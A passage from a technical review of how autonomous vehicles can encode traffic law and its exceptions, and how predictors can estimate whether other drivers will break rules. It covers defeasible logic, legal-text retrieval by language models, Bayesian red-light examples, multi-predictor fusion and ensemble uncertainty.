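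When Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance formula requires a safe gap throughout a recording, except for 3 s after another car cuts in, so one brief lapse counts as a violation. German practice is more lenient. According to *Table of fines*, a short gap is not always an offence, because ordinary variations in traffic can shrink it through no fault of the driver. A predictor that used the distance formula to define lawful driving would classify more than a third of these drivers as rule-breakers.

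The word "generally" causes a separate difficulty, because nobody can list all the exceptions it allows. Westhofen and colleagues wrote two formulas to handle this. One confirms compliance and exempts only vehicles in a convoy. The other reports a violation only when a car is outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 m/s. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s as a queue starts to move therefore gets neither verdict, and a lawyer would have to judge the case. This is a sensible way to check recorded drives, but a planner still has to choose a following distance in such cases.

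### Crossing a solid line

Other rules are clear but have exceptions. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) describes a car stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture. A solid line separates the car's lane from the oncoming one, so if the rule is applied strictly, the car has to wait until the truck leaves. A human driver would wait a while, check that the other lane was clear and drive round the truck.

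Morignot and Nashashibi wrote this behaviour as a rule in a logic that can add conclusions but never withdraw them, which seriously limits how it can handle exceptions. If the system has concluded that crossing is forbidden, learning that the truck is blocking the lane can't cancel that conclusion. They worked around this by keeping the manoeuvre labelled "illegal" and letting the car perform it anyway once its waiting time had run out.

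Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions directly. "Deontic" means that it has operators for what is forbidden, permitted and obligatory, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion. The solid line needs a base rule, an overriding rule and a statement of priority:

- r1: there is a solid line beside the lane ⇒ crossing it is forbidden
- r2: a stalled vehicle blocks the lane, and the oncoming lane is clear ⇒ crossing the line is permitted
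- r2 > r1

On an ordinary stretch of road, only r1 applies. Behind the stalled vehicle, both rules apply and conflict, and the last line gives r2 priority. If an oncoming car appears, r2's condition is no longer met and the prohibition applies again. Britain's Highway Code makes a similar exception, letting drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear.

When traffic law makes an exception for crossing the line, crossing it is not a violation. A rulebook would still count it as one, although a higher-ranked rule might justify it. This difference affects how a self-driving car should interpret other people's driving, because an oncoming driver who crosses the line to pass a stalled van may be obeying the law.

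In the same workshop volume, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake. They wrote the prohibition as the base rule and added a permission that overrides it when both conditions are met. The logic handles "unless" well, but it treats "can safely overtake" as a single true-or-false statement, so other software has to determine whether it is true.

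Bhuiyan and colleagues tested a compliance checker built on these rules by asking ordinary drivers and experts to judge 40 overtaking manoeuvres. People agreed with the checker's verdict 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% of the time in borderline ones. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that those cases were indeed borderline, but badly placed thresholds in the checker would also produce a similar figure.

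### Police officers and necessity

Developers can write a police officer's order as another rule that overrides a green light. German law gives police signals precedence over all other traffic rules but doesn't release drivers from their duty of care, so a driver who is waved through still has to look. Recognising the officer and the gesture is harder than writing the rule, and Waymo's vehicles have sometimes failed to do it.

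Necessity is a general legal defence for somebody who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. It can apply even if no traffic rule mentions the situation. The details vary by country, but courts usually ask whether the danger was immediate, whether there was a lawful way to avoid it, and whether the harm prevented outweighed the harm done. Many also reject the defence if the person created the danger.

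In the red-light example, the ego vehicle can stop before the conflict area if it brakes within 1.4 s, so until then it does not need to break a rule. After that, swerving over a solid line into an empty lane might be the only way to avoid the crossing car. A planner could test for this by checking that every lawful manoeuvre leads to a collision and that the unlawful one endangers nobody else. It would be harder for the planner to check that its own late braking had not created the emergency.

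A court considers necessity only after the event. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) takes a similar approach in a simulation of junction rules from the Highway Code. Software agents called monitors record possible violations, and others called validators later decide whether each was punishable or fell under an exception. The vehicles also have to distinguish between two kinds of rule, because software that treated both alike would be either too rigid or too lax. Breaking a rule that uses "MUST" in capitals is an offence under a specific law, whereas "should" mostly describes what a good driver does.

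### How far a vehicle may depart from the letter of the law

Engineers and lawyers disagree about how much freedom a manufacturer should give its vehicles to break a written rule. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford who worked on the question with Ford, argues for very little. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he bases his answer on the social contract among drivers, as shaped by traffic law and the courts' interpretation of it. Under this contract, drivers owe each other a duty of care, which means following the traffic code except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision.

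In Gerdes's view, a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way may violate the traffic code without breaking the law. He doesn't accept that a car may speed just because everybody else does. Some developers favour this, calling it naturalistic driving, and it would keep the car from holding up traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues reply that strict compliance need not disturb the flow, since automated vehicles react faster than people.

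For Gerdes, the duty of care also covers drivers who have breached it. If somebody runs a red light, the self-driving car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, except swerve into a third person who was obeying the law. The car could then choose a fatal collision with the offender over a minor one with a bystander, as it could under a rulebook that ranks fault above harm. Gerdes answers that no system can know in the moment who would be hurt or how badly. A car can't predict injuries, but it can estimate impact speeds, and his principle ignores even a large difference between them. The principle also requires the car to identify the offender correctly, and a driver whom an officer waves through a red light has not broken the law.

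The unloading truck is a harder case for Gerdes because the car is stuck but not at risk of a collision. Under his principle, the car must wait unless the written law has an exception. Morignot and Nashashibi would let it cross the line, since nobody would blame a human for doing so safely after a reasonable delay. But leaving such exceptions to engineers can be dangerous. When the pavement was the only way round, their own system drove onto it, and the published rule for this doesn't require the pavement to be clear of people. It would be safer for legislators to write the exception, as Britain has done for stationary vehicles.

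Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence and law, found in a 2017 case study that Dutch traffic law has the features that have long made law difficult for software, including exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and a reliance on common sense. Somebody therefore has to interpret the law before a vehicle can follow it. Manufacturers can't wait for every question of interpretation to be settled. They have to choose one reading, and can at least publish it so that regulators and courts can correct it.

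A stricter view is that manufacturers should never program a car to break traffic law, because of the legal risk. Sartor and colleagues note that when a vehicle drives itself, liability falls mostly on its manufacturer and programmers, who have to determine its general behaviour before it is on the road. A person who crosses a solid line decides on the spot, but a manufacturer decides months earlier, in writing, and for every car it sells, which gives an injured person's lawyer plenty of evidence.

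But refusing to program violations also carries a legal risk. Sartor and colleagues expect courts to compare an automated vehicle with a human who takes due care, and a careful human would cross the line into an empty lane to avoid killing a cyclist. A manufacturer whose car stayed in its lane and hit the cyclist would struggle to defend that behavior. This argument is convincing for emergencies, but a manufacturer could not use it to defend programming its cars to speed.

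### Language models that read the law

Experts take a long time to write formulas by hand and have to revise them whenever the law changes. Language models might be able to write the formulas from the legal text. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that looks up the relevant law when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights. A language model then advises the planner to stop.

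The first difficulty is finding the provisions that apply. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the situations it covers, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". They asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which tags belonged to each provision. Without further training, it found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. For example, it often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to crosswalks, even if they had nothing to do with crosswalks. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of the tags the model chose were correct, but it found only 39% of the correct tags.

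Jian and colleagues did better by training a short prompt for each tag while leaving the model unchanged. This version found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of the tags it chose were correct. When the car meets a new scene, the system retrieves each provision whose tags are all present, and the language model turns it into things the car must or must not do. A single missing tag prevents a provision from being retrieved, so if the perception system doesn't report roadworks, the planner never receives the law on roadworks.

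The derived requirements were tested on 896 combinations of tags from Chinese traffic scenes and scored from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with requirements written by experts. They scored 0.73 for things the car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. However, a high score doesn't guarantee a correct rule. "Give way to traffic from the left" and "give way to traffic from the right" differ by one word, so they overlap almost completely even though they require different things.

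A car that misses, misreads or invents a traffic rule might brake when no rule requires it and be hit from behind, or fail to give way when it should. It might also expect other drivers to follow an invented rule and treat them as offenders when they don't. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a safeguard in which a language model proposes the manoeuvre and separate software checks it against formal versions of the traffic rules, including the German distance rule. This protects against a model that misunderstands its instructions, as long as the formal rules are right.

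Human experts also make mistakes when encoding exceptions. Queensland's Rule 141 allows a driver to pass a stationary vehicle on its left if this is safe. In the version Bhuiyan and colleagues published, the exception applies only if the driver can pass in a marked lane, a condition that belongs to a different exception in the same rule. On a road without lane markings, their software would wrongly forbid the manoeuvre. Westhofen and colleagues warn of a subtler error, in which lawyers and engineers use the same word differently. If engineers train a detector of "vehicles" only on vehicles with road wheels, the car may not apply the distance rule to a tram, although a lawyer would.

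Jian and colleagues also used their derived rules to monitor 20 self-driving systems in a Chinese competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the systems would break rules in ordinary traffic.

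### Training a driving model on the rules

Developers can also build traffic rules into a policy's training. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that turns a camera image into a steering and throttle command. Three hand-written checks, based on the UK Highway Code, cover safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users. The model first learned to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing the checks and penalised it for straying from the automated driver's actions.

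On about 3,600 new images, reinforcement learning raised the share of checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. Despite its high overall score, the model trained by imitation alone never slowed down for pedestrians when the rule on giving way required it, and it passed the speed check on icy roads only 44% of the time. The best version after reinforcement learning passed both checks every time. Following distance barely improved, perhaps because it also depends on what the vehicle in front does.

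These results come from single images, and the model never had to drive. The same checks supplied both the reward and the final score. A second AI model identified what was in each image for the checks, so if it missed a pedestrian, the rule on giving way didn't apply and the driving model couldn't fail it.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests planners in closed loop on 34 traffic signs, using Russian rules and road layouts from Moscow. Each scene is designed to provoke a violation. For example, the shortest route might lead through a no-entry sign, or a line of cars might arrive on the main road just as the car being tested reaches a give-way sign. The main score is the percentage of runs in which the car both obeys the sign being tested and reaches its destination. It is calculated separately for 29 types of scenario and then averaged, so that every type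 counts equally.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed the sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (car-following formula) | 66% | 21% | 7.2% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 74% | 21% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation learning) | 56% | 43% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 trained on rule-following examples | 75% | 12% | 72.3% |
| IDM with rules imposed | 79% | 16% | 76.9% |
| CaRL with rules imposed | 81% | 13% | 80.0% |

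The standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%, with a variant of IDM scoring highest. CaRL had the lowest score even though it reached its destination most often, so a planner can do well on the usual measures while ignoring the signs. But the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules that the signs imposed, so their low scores mostly show the effect of lacking this information. The retrained PlanT-2 received the signs as an input. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the signs' identity from it in a sample of 580 runs, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

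Hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, used the signs more effectively than training on examples did. With them, even IDM beat the retrained network. Most of the network's remaining failures came after it had obeyed the sign. It obeyed in 96.6% of runs, but in about a quarter of all runs it obeyed and then crashed, left the road or otherwise failed to arrive. It disobeyed mostly at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it had to respond to other road users and complied about 81% of the time.

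TrafficSignBench avoids most problems of interpretation. Smirnova and colleagues left out signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, gave the planners perfect information about the remaining signs, and built each scene around a single rule. The test therefore measures how well a planner obeys a clear instruction, but provides little evidence of whether the planner could identify when an exception applies.

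## Estimating whether another driver will obey

Manas and colleagues' survey describes two ways a predictor can use traffic rules. It can assume that other drivers will obey, which rules out many paths and simplifies the forecast. Or it can treat obedience as uncertain and estimate from each driver's behaviour whether a violation is coming. In the red-light example, the first kind of predictor forecasts a stop for as long as the light is red, while the second lowers the probability of a stop as the crossing car gets closer without braking.

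### Bayes' rule at the red light

Bayes' rule gives the size of this change. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the probability before the evidence, which here is the share of drivers who run this light. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among drivers who will run the light than among those who will stop.

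The inputs in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose one driver in 1,000 runs the light. At 1.39 s, the ego vehicle's last chance to stop before the conflict area, the crossing car is 19 m from its stop line, travelling at 15 m/s and not braking. Suppose 95% of drivers who will run the light approach like this, compared with 0.5% of those who will stop. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. The odds that the crossing driver will run the light rise from 1:999 to 190:999, a probability of 190 / (190 + 999) = 16%.

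Counting cars gives the same answer. In 100,000 approaches, 100 drivers run the light, and 95 of them are not braking at 19 m. About 500 of the 99,900 drivers who stop are also not braking at that point. So 95 of the 595 cars that are not braking at 19 m run the light.

If only one driver in 100,000 runs the light, the same evidence raises the probability to just 0.2%. A learned predictor can easily start from a prior that low, because training does little to correct its errors about rare events. The table shows how the probability changes over time. The shares in its second column are again invented, and 95% of the drivers who run the light are not braking at any of these times.

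| Time | Share of stopping drivers not yet braking | Likelihood ratio | Probability with prior of 1 in 1,000 | Probability with prior of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 25% | 3.8 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 1.00 s | 4% | 24 | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 1.39 s | 0.5% | 190 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 1.73 s | 0% | unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The prior affects the result until 1.73 s, when the car can no longer stop at its line. At 1.39 s, a hundredfold error in the prior still causes an 84-fold error in the result.

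The ratios in successive rows can't be combined by multiplying them. A car that isn't braking at 1.39 s almost certainly wasn't braking at 1.00 s either, so the later observation already includes most of the information in the earlier one. Multiplying 3.8, 24 and 190 would give a probability of about 95% instead of 16%.

### Where the inputs could come from

Recent measurements give some idea of how many stopping drivers brake this late. Khoshkdahan and colleagues recorded 274 runs in which drivers chose to stop for a yellow light, and when the light changed, none needed more than 4.15 m/s² to stop. The deceleration the crossing car needs passes that value at 0.86 s and reaches 5.9 m/s² at 1.39 s, well outside the recorded range.

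Even with no such driver in 274 runs, the true share could be about 1%, which would lower the 16% to 9%. A share of 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The test conditions also differed from the example. The researchers chose when the light changed, the road had no other traffic, and the drivers knew they were in a study. A driver who notices late that a light is already red can't lawfully continue, and may brake much harder than someone reacting to yellow. Ordinary drivers can stop this hard, and those in the study gave braking of about 5.2 to 7.5 m/s² a middling comfort score.

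Drivers also differ from one another. In 92% of runs, a model that used only speed and required braking correctly predicted whether a driver would stop for the yellow light. Its accuracy fell to 88% for drivers not in its training data.

The prior depends heavily on the place. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports drone recordings of six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. The highest rates of red-light running by motor vehicles were 18% and 14%, both at junctions in Chongqing. The evidence in the example would raise a prior of 18% to 98%. The type of road user matters too, since 42% of bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles ran the red light at the junction in Tianjin.

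These rates may be too high. Software produced the labels by comparing vehicle tracks with maps and signal timings, and Li and colleagues have not yet finished checking them by hand. Yan and colleagues found with the Waymo recordings that errors in signal data can greatly inflate the apparent number of violations. If the labels prove accurate, the 19,550 vehicle violations in the Chinese data would be useful for testing forecasts.

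A driver's record could also adjust the prior. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) proposes judging drivers by how often they have violated others' right of way. This might work for a car that the ego vehicle has followed for several minutes, but the crossing car has been in view for only a few seconds, so it has no record to use.

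Even with good inputs, developers would have to check the resulting probability against what drivers do. To confirm a figure of 16% to within about three percentage points, they would need to observe about 600 cars in the same situation.

### Forecasting the violation itself

A system can also learn to forecast violations directly. Some earlier systems changed their forecast of a driver only after they had observed a violation. Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021) point out in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that waiting for a violation works for speeding but may be too late when someone runs a red light. They trained neural networks to forecast violations up to 4 seconds ahead.

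The networks' main inputs are satisfaction margins from the previous 1.6 s. A shrinking margin shows that a driver is getting closer to breaking a rule. The networks can receive the margin for a whole rule and for each of its parts. For the safe-distance rule, the parts include how much spare distance the driver has and whether the two vehicles are in the same lane. The networks output a separate forecast for each of the next 20 time steps of 0.2 s. For the crossing car, a natural input would be its braking reserve, which shrinks as the car nears the line without slowing.

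Gressenbuch and Althoff tested the method on 110,000 recorded journeys on German motorways. The results depended strongly on the rule.

| Rule | Time steps in violation | Forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 36.65% | high throughout the 4 s |
| Keep a safe distance | 11.47% | declines further ahead |
| Don't brake hard without reason | 0.02% | poor, with no violations recognised beyond about 2 s |

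Forecasting violations directly worked better for the distance rule than the more obvious method of predicting a vehicle's path and then checking it for violations. The two methods worked equally well for speeding. For unnecessary braking, direct forecasting was better up to 2.4 s ahead and worse after that.

Speeding is easy to forecast because drivers who are speeding now will probably still be speeding in four seconds. Running a red light is more like unnecessary braking, because both are rare, one-off events. It gives more warning, though, because the car fails to slow down, whereas unnecessary braking by definition has no visible cause. These motorway tests don't show how much that warning would help. Manas and colleagues write that the method improved forecasts of events such as illegal lane changes, but none of the three rules concerned lane changes.

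The network's raw output would also mislead a planner that treated it as a probability. Gressenbuch and Althoff raised the share of violations in the training examples to 40% so that the networks had enough to learn from. For unnecessary braking, the true share is 0.02%. If this difference were the only distortion, an output of 50% would correspond to a real probability of about 0.03%. They raised an alarm when the output exceeded a threshold, which they set by giving missed violations more weight than false alarms. A planner that weighs risks would need the corrected probability.

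Later work has not solved this problem. Manas and colleagues cite the planner by Huang and colleagues as a way to prepare for other people's violations, but that planner rewards the ego vehicle for its own compliance.

### Dividing trust between two predictors

A model that forecasts violations needs recorded violations to learn from. A system can avoid this by running two predictors with different assumptions and relying on the one that has recently fitted the driver's behavior better. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) combines Trajectron++, which learned from recordings, with a predictor based on ranked rules.

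The rule-based predictor generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and scores them by four rules. In order of priority, these are to avoid collisions, follow the centre of the lane, point along the lane and keep to the speed limit. A path with score Rᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(Rᵢ / ζ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ / ζ).

The number ζ controls how closely the predictor assumes people follow the rules. A small ζ puts nearly all the probability on the best path, while a large ζ spreads it over all the paths.

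Let b be the trust in the learned predictor, so that 1 − b is the trust in the rule-based one. Every 0.5 s the system compares the vehicle's new position with what each predictor forecast, and calculates

α = (L_learned × b) / (L_rules × (1 − b)),

where each L measures how well that predictor's forecast fitted. The new trust is

b_new = (1 − γ) × α^η / (1 + α^η) + γ × b₀.

In the tests, η was 0.1, so trust changes slowly. The initial trust b₀ was 0.5 and γ was 0.02, so the last term gives each predictor at least 1% of the trust in case the driver's behaviour changes. The system then draws 20 paths from the two predictors in proportion to b.

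With these settings, trust hardly changes. If the learned predictor fits an observation 190 times better, ordinary Bayesian updating would raise b from 50% to 99.5%. This formula raises it to 63%, and repeating the observation never raises it above 64%. The exponent η weakens the effect of both the earlier trust and the new evidence, so each update discards most of the effect of earlier observations.

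Veer and colleagues update cautiously because neither predictor describes all real behaviour and ordinary updating can produce overconfident estimates. But faster updating made the results only slightly worse. The mixture fell short of the best result by an average of 4.7% with η at 0.1 and 5.4% with η at 1.

They tested the method on three collections of recorded driving. The table gives the errors in metres over the next 4 s.

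| Data | Measure | Learned | Rule-based | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan-mini | average of 20 paths | 2.38 | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| nuPlan-mini | closest path | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| nuScenes | average of 20 paths | 2.40 | 1.82 | 2.09 |
| nuScenes | closest path | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Lyft | average of 20 paths | 2.78 | 2.36 | 2.55 |
| Lyft | closest path | 1.05 | 1.53 | 0.85 |

The rule-based predictor had the lowest average error on all three, but the mixture most often included a path close to the real one. In the worst tenth of nuPlan-mini cases, the mixture's average error was 4.3 m, compared with 5.4 m for the learned predictor and 5.1 m for the rule-based one. On nuScenes the learned predictor was slightly better in the worst tenth.

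These gains have little to do with rule-breaking. The rule-based predictor picks one lane for each vehicle, so its prediction is badly wrong if the driver takes another, while the learned predictor often covers that case. The rule-based predictor has no rules for traffic lights. In the red-light example, it would favour paths on which the crossing car avoids the ego vehicle, because avoiding collisions is its top rule. The learned predictor would probably also forecast a stop, since cars stop at red lights in its recordings. Shifting trust between the two would therefore not produce a warning. Veer and colleagues left closed-loop tests to future work.

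A planner that draws 20 paths can also miss unlikely risks. If the crossing car has a 16% probability of running the light, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 20 independent paths includes the violation. If the probability is 0.2%, that chance is only 4%.

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024), a later system from an overlapping team, relies more on the rules when a scene is unfamiliar. It counts the rules as a fixed number of imaginary examples, and a network estimates how many similar real examples the training data contained. The system adds the two sets of counts, so the rules dominate when there are few real examples. When it planned the ego vehicle's own path in unfamiliar scenes, it did on average 38% better on safety measures than a planner trained by imitation alone.

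The same design could be dangerous for predicting other people. Its rules include obeying traffic lights. Suppose the rules count as 100 examples of cars that stopped, and the network finds the equivalent of three similar approaches, all by drivers who ran the light. The predicted probability of a violation is then 3 / 103, or about 3%. The less familiar the crossing car's behaviour is, the more firmly the system predicts that the driver will obey. Falling back on the rules is sensible for the ego vehicle because the system controls whether that vehicle follows them.

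### Widening the forecast

When a person's behaviour stops fitting the model, a system can also become less certain about everything that person might do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built such a predictor for a small drone flying near a walking person. The model gives each possible action a value Q, which is higher the better the action serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of an action u is

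P(u) = exp(β × Q(u)) / Σ exp(β × Q(u′)),

where the sum covers every action u′ that the person could take.

At β = 0, the model treats all actions as equally likely, and at high β, it expects the person to almost always take the best one. Researchers usually call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the system's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks around a puddle that the system can't see looks irrational under the model, but only because the model leaves out the puddle. The system keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every observed movement. It also gradually discounts older observations, so confidence can recover.

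A simplified example with the crossing car shows how quickly the estimate can change. Suppose the driver chooses between braking and not braking at each step, and the value of braking is 1 higher than that of not braking. The model's probability of not braking is 0.7% with β = 5 and 38% with β = 0.5. The system initially assigns a 99% probability to the higher β. The probability of the lower β rises from 1% to 36% after one step without braking, and to 97% after two. The forecast chance that the driver won't brake at the next step rises from 1% to 14% and then to 37%.

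The forecast widens, but it still doesn't describe a driver who hasn't noticed the light. In the model, the driver makes a new choice at every step, so even with β = 0.5, the probability of five more steps without braking is 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%. An inattentive driver is much more likely to carry on at the same speed, because they don't reconsider at each step.

Fisac and colleagues tested their adaptive method by simulating a drone among 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They compared it with versions whose confidence was fixed high (β = 10) or low (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well. When people avoided a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive version generally kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, the adaptive version kept about the same distance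 and arrived several seconds sooner.

The results show that a system can reserve extra caution for situations that require it. But the people walked at about 1 m/s, and their recorded movements didn't respond to the drone. A drone near a walking person has more time to lower its confidence in its model than a car approaching a junction at 14 m/s.

### Several models of the same driver

A separate model of an inattentive driver would deal with the problem of repeated choices. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating β together with a driver's mode, such as distracted, cautious or aggressive. Continuing at 15 m/s would be normal under the distracted mode, so each moment without braking would make that mode more likely.

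André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a more general version in an interview for *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018). Platzer develops software for proving mathematically that vehicles and other machines behave safely. Such a proof depends on a model of the world, which may be wrong, for instance if it treats a car that is slowing down as speeding up. A driver ahead might be looking for a parking space, hurrying somewhere or about to change lanes. Platzer suggested keeping several models and complying with "the ones that may be the best possible explanation of reality". He described this as the next stage of his research and gave no test results.

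The system has to keep the less likely model of the other driver and pass its probability to the planner. At 1.39 s in the example, the likeliest model is still that the driver will stop, with a probability of 84%. A system that switched completely to that model would ignore the 16% chance of a violation until it was too late to stop. With both models available, the planner must decide whether 16% justifies braking.

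The models should also include lawful reasons for not stopping, such as a police officer waving traffic through from the side road, because a model can't distinguish these cases from violations using the crossing car's speed alone.

### Behaviour outside every model

All these methods can identify a driver's behaviour only if somebody included it among the possibilities. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however strong the evidence. Manas and colleagues give the example of a predictor that recognises a "no U-turn" sign and assigns a U-turn essentially no probability. If that probability is exactly zero, the predictor will still rule out the U-turn when the car is halfway round. If it is one in a million, evidence that is a million times more likely when a driver is making a U-turn than when they aren't would raise it to 50%.

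Behaviour that nobody thought of is harder to protect against. Bayesian updating compares the models only with each other, so the system can become nearly certain of one model even if all of them fit badly. Suppose a driver brakes as if to stop, then accelerates across the line. This has a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other. If the system trusted both models equally beforehand, it will now be 99.9% sure of the first, even though the driver's behaviour was almost impossible under that model too.

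Confidence-aware prediction offers some protection because lowering β spreads probability more evenly across the listed actions, without requiring an explanation of why a person might take them. The 1% minimum in multi-predictor fusion offers less, since it keeps either predictor from being ignored entirely but does not add actions that both leave out.

Having a complete set of models would not make the evidence arrive sooner. With a prior of one in 1,000, the probability in the example rises from 2.3% to 16% in the last 0.39 s before the ego vehicle's deadline. A system that updated every half second, as Veer and colleagues' does, would make its last update before the deadline at 1.00 s, so it would still be using the 2.3% estimate.

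An earlier sign would help more than faster updates. Suppose a camera shows at 0.50 s that the driver is looking down at a phone, and that this is 20 times as common among drivers who run the light as among those who stop. If this sign is independent of the lack of braking, the probability that the driver will run the light rises from 0.4% to 7%, almost 0.9 s before the ego vehicle's last chance to stop.

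## Detecting situations the model does not know

A predictor outputs probabilities for every scene, even one unlike anything in its training data. If the system could detect that those probabilities were unreliable, it could slow down even when it could not predict what would happen next. In the red-light example, the warning would have to come within 1.4 s, because after that the ego vehicle can no longer stop before the conflict area.

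### Disagreement between models

The standard way to check a network's reliability is to train several networks and compare their answers. Building and using such an ensemble takes four steps:

1. Developers draw a separate random sample of the training data for each network, so that some recordings appear twice in a sample and others not at all.
2. They give each network different random starting parameters and train it as usual.
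3. On the road, every network makes a forecast for the same scene.
4. The system measures how much the forecasts differ.

The networks usually agree when there are many recordings of a situation, because they have all fitted much the same examples. When there are few, training does little to make their answers match, so the system treats disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The average forecast can hide this disagreement. Suppose two networks each give the crossing car a 50% chance of stopping. They agree that the outcome is a coin toss. If one gives 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but at least one network is badly wrong. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates the two cases:

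epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the separate forecasts.

This gives 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 nats in the first case and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats in the second.

Ensembles are slow because every network has to process every scene. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured 38.7 ms for an ensemble and 29.4 ms for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Marvi and colleagues used dropout in self-play, and their most uncertain simulated drivers failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain.

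### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose the ego vehicle's plan. Each network k gives a plan y a score, log q_k(y | x), for how likely an expert would be to drive that way in scene x. Their method, robust imitative planning, picks the plan whose worst score is best:

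y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x).

The full version adds a term for reaching the destination. The scores in this table are invented.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 |
| Brake gently | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A planner that used only network 1 or the average would carry on. Robust imitative planning brakes because network 3 gives a very low score to carrying on.

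Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one simulated town and tested them on types of road the town didn't have. The table shows the share of drives that reached the destination without a crash or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
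| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The planner that used the best score did worse than a single network on turns and roundabouts, so the improvement came from caution and not simply from having more networks. But even the cautious planner failed on most roundabouts.

The researchers also examined 50 crashes for each method. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning four seconds before the crash, but a single network's own score was not. These crashes happened on unfamiliar roads, which a car's sensors can detect well in advance. In the red-light example, by contrast, the crossing car is still nearly 60 m from its stop line four seconds before the collision and looks like any other car approaching a red light.

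The scores also measure how closely a plan resembles expert driving, not how dangerous it is. Experts rarely brake at a green light, so all the networks might give the highest score to driving on, and the worst-case rule would then select that plan too.

More recent planners often use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path in small steps. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) generate 128 candidate paths for each scene. A simple safety rule based on these paths raised their system's driving score by 1.7% in simulation. *Mimir* (2025), which describes another diffusion planner, argues that ensembles need far more resources to deploy because they require several trained models.

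The method that needs less computation measures something slightly different. If the 128 paths come from one network, they show the range of driving that this network rates as plausible. A confident mistake by the network would probably affect all 128.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to draw a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. This gives a planner an expected error rate for the forecast, which a disagreement value such as 0.6 nats does not provide.

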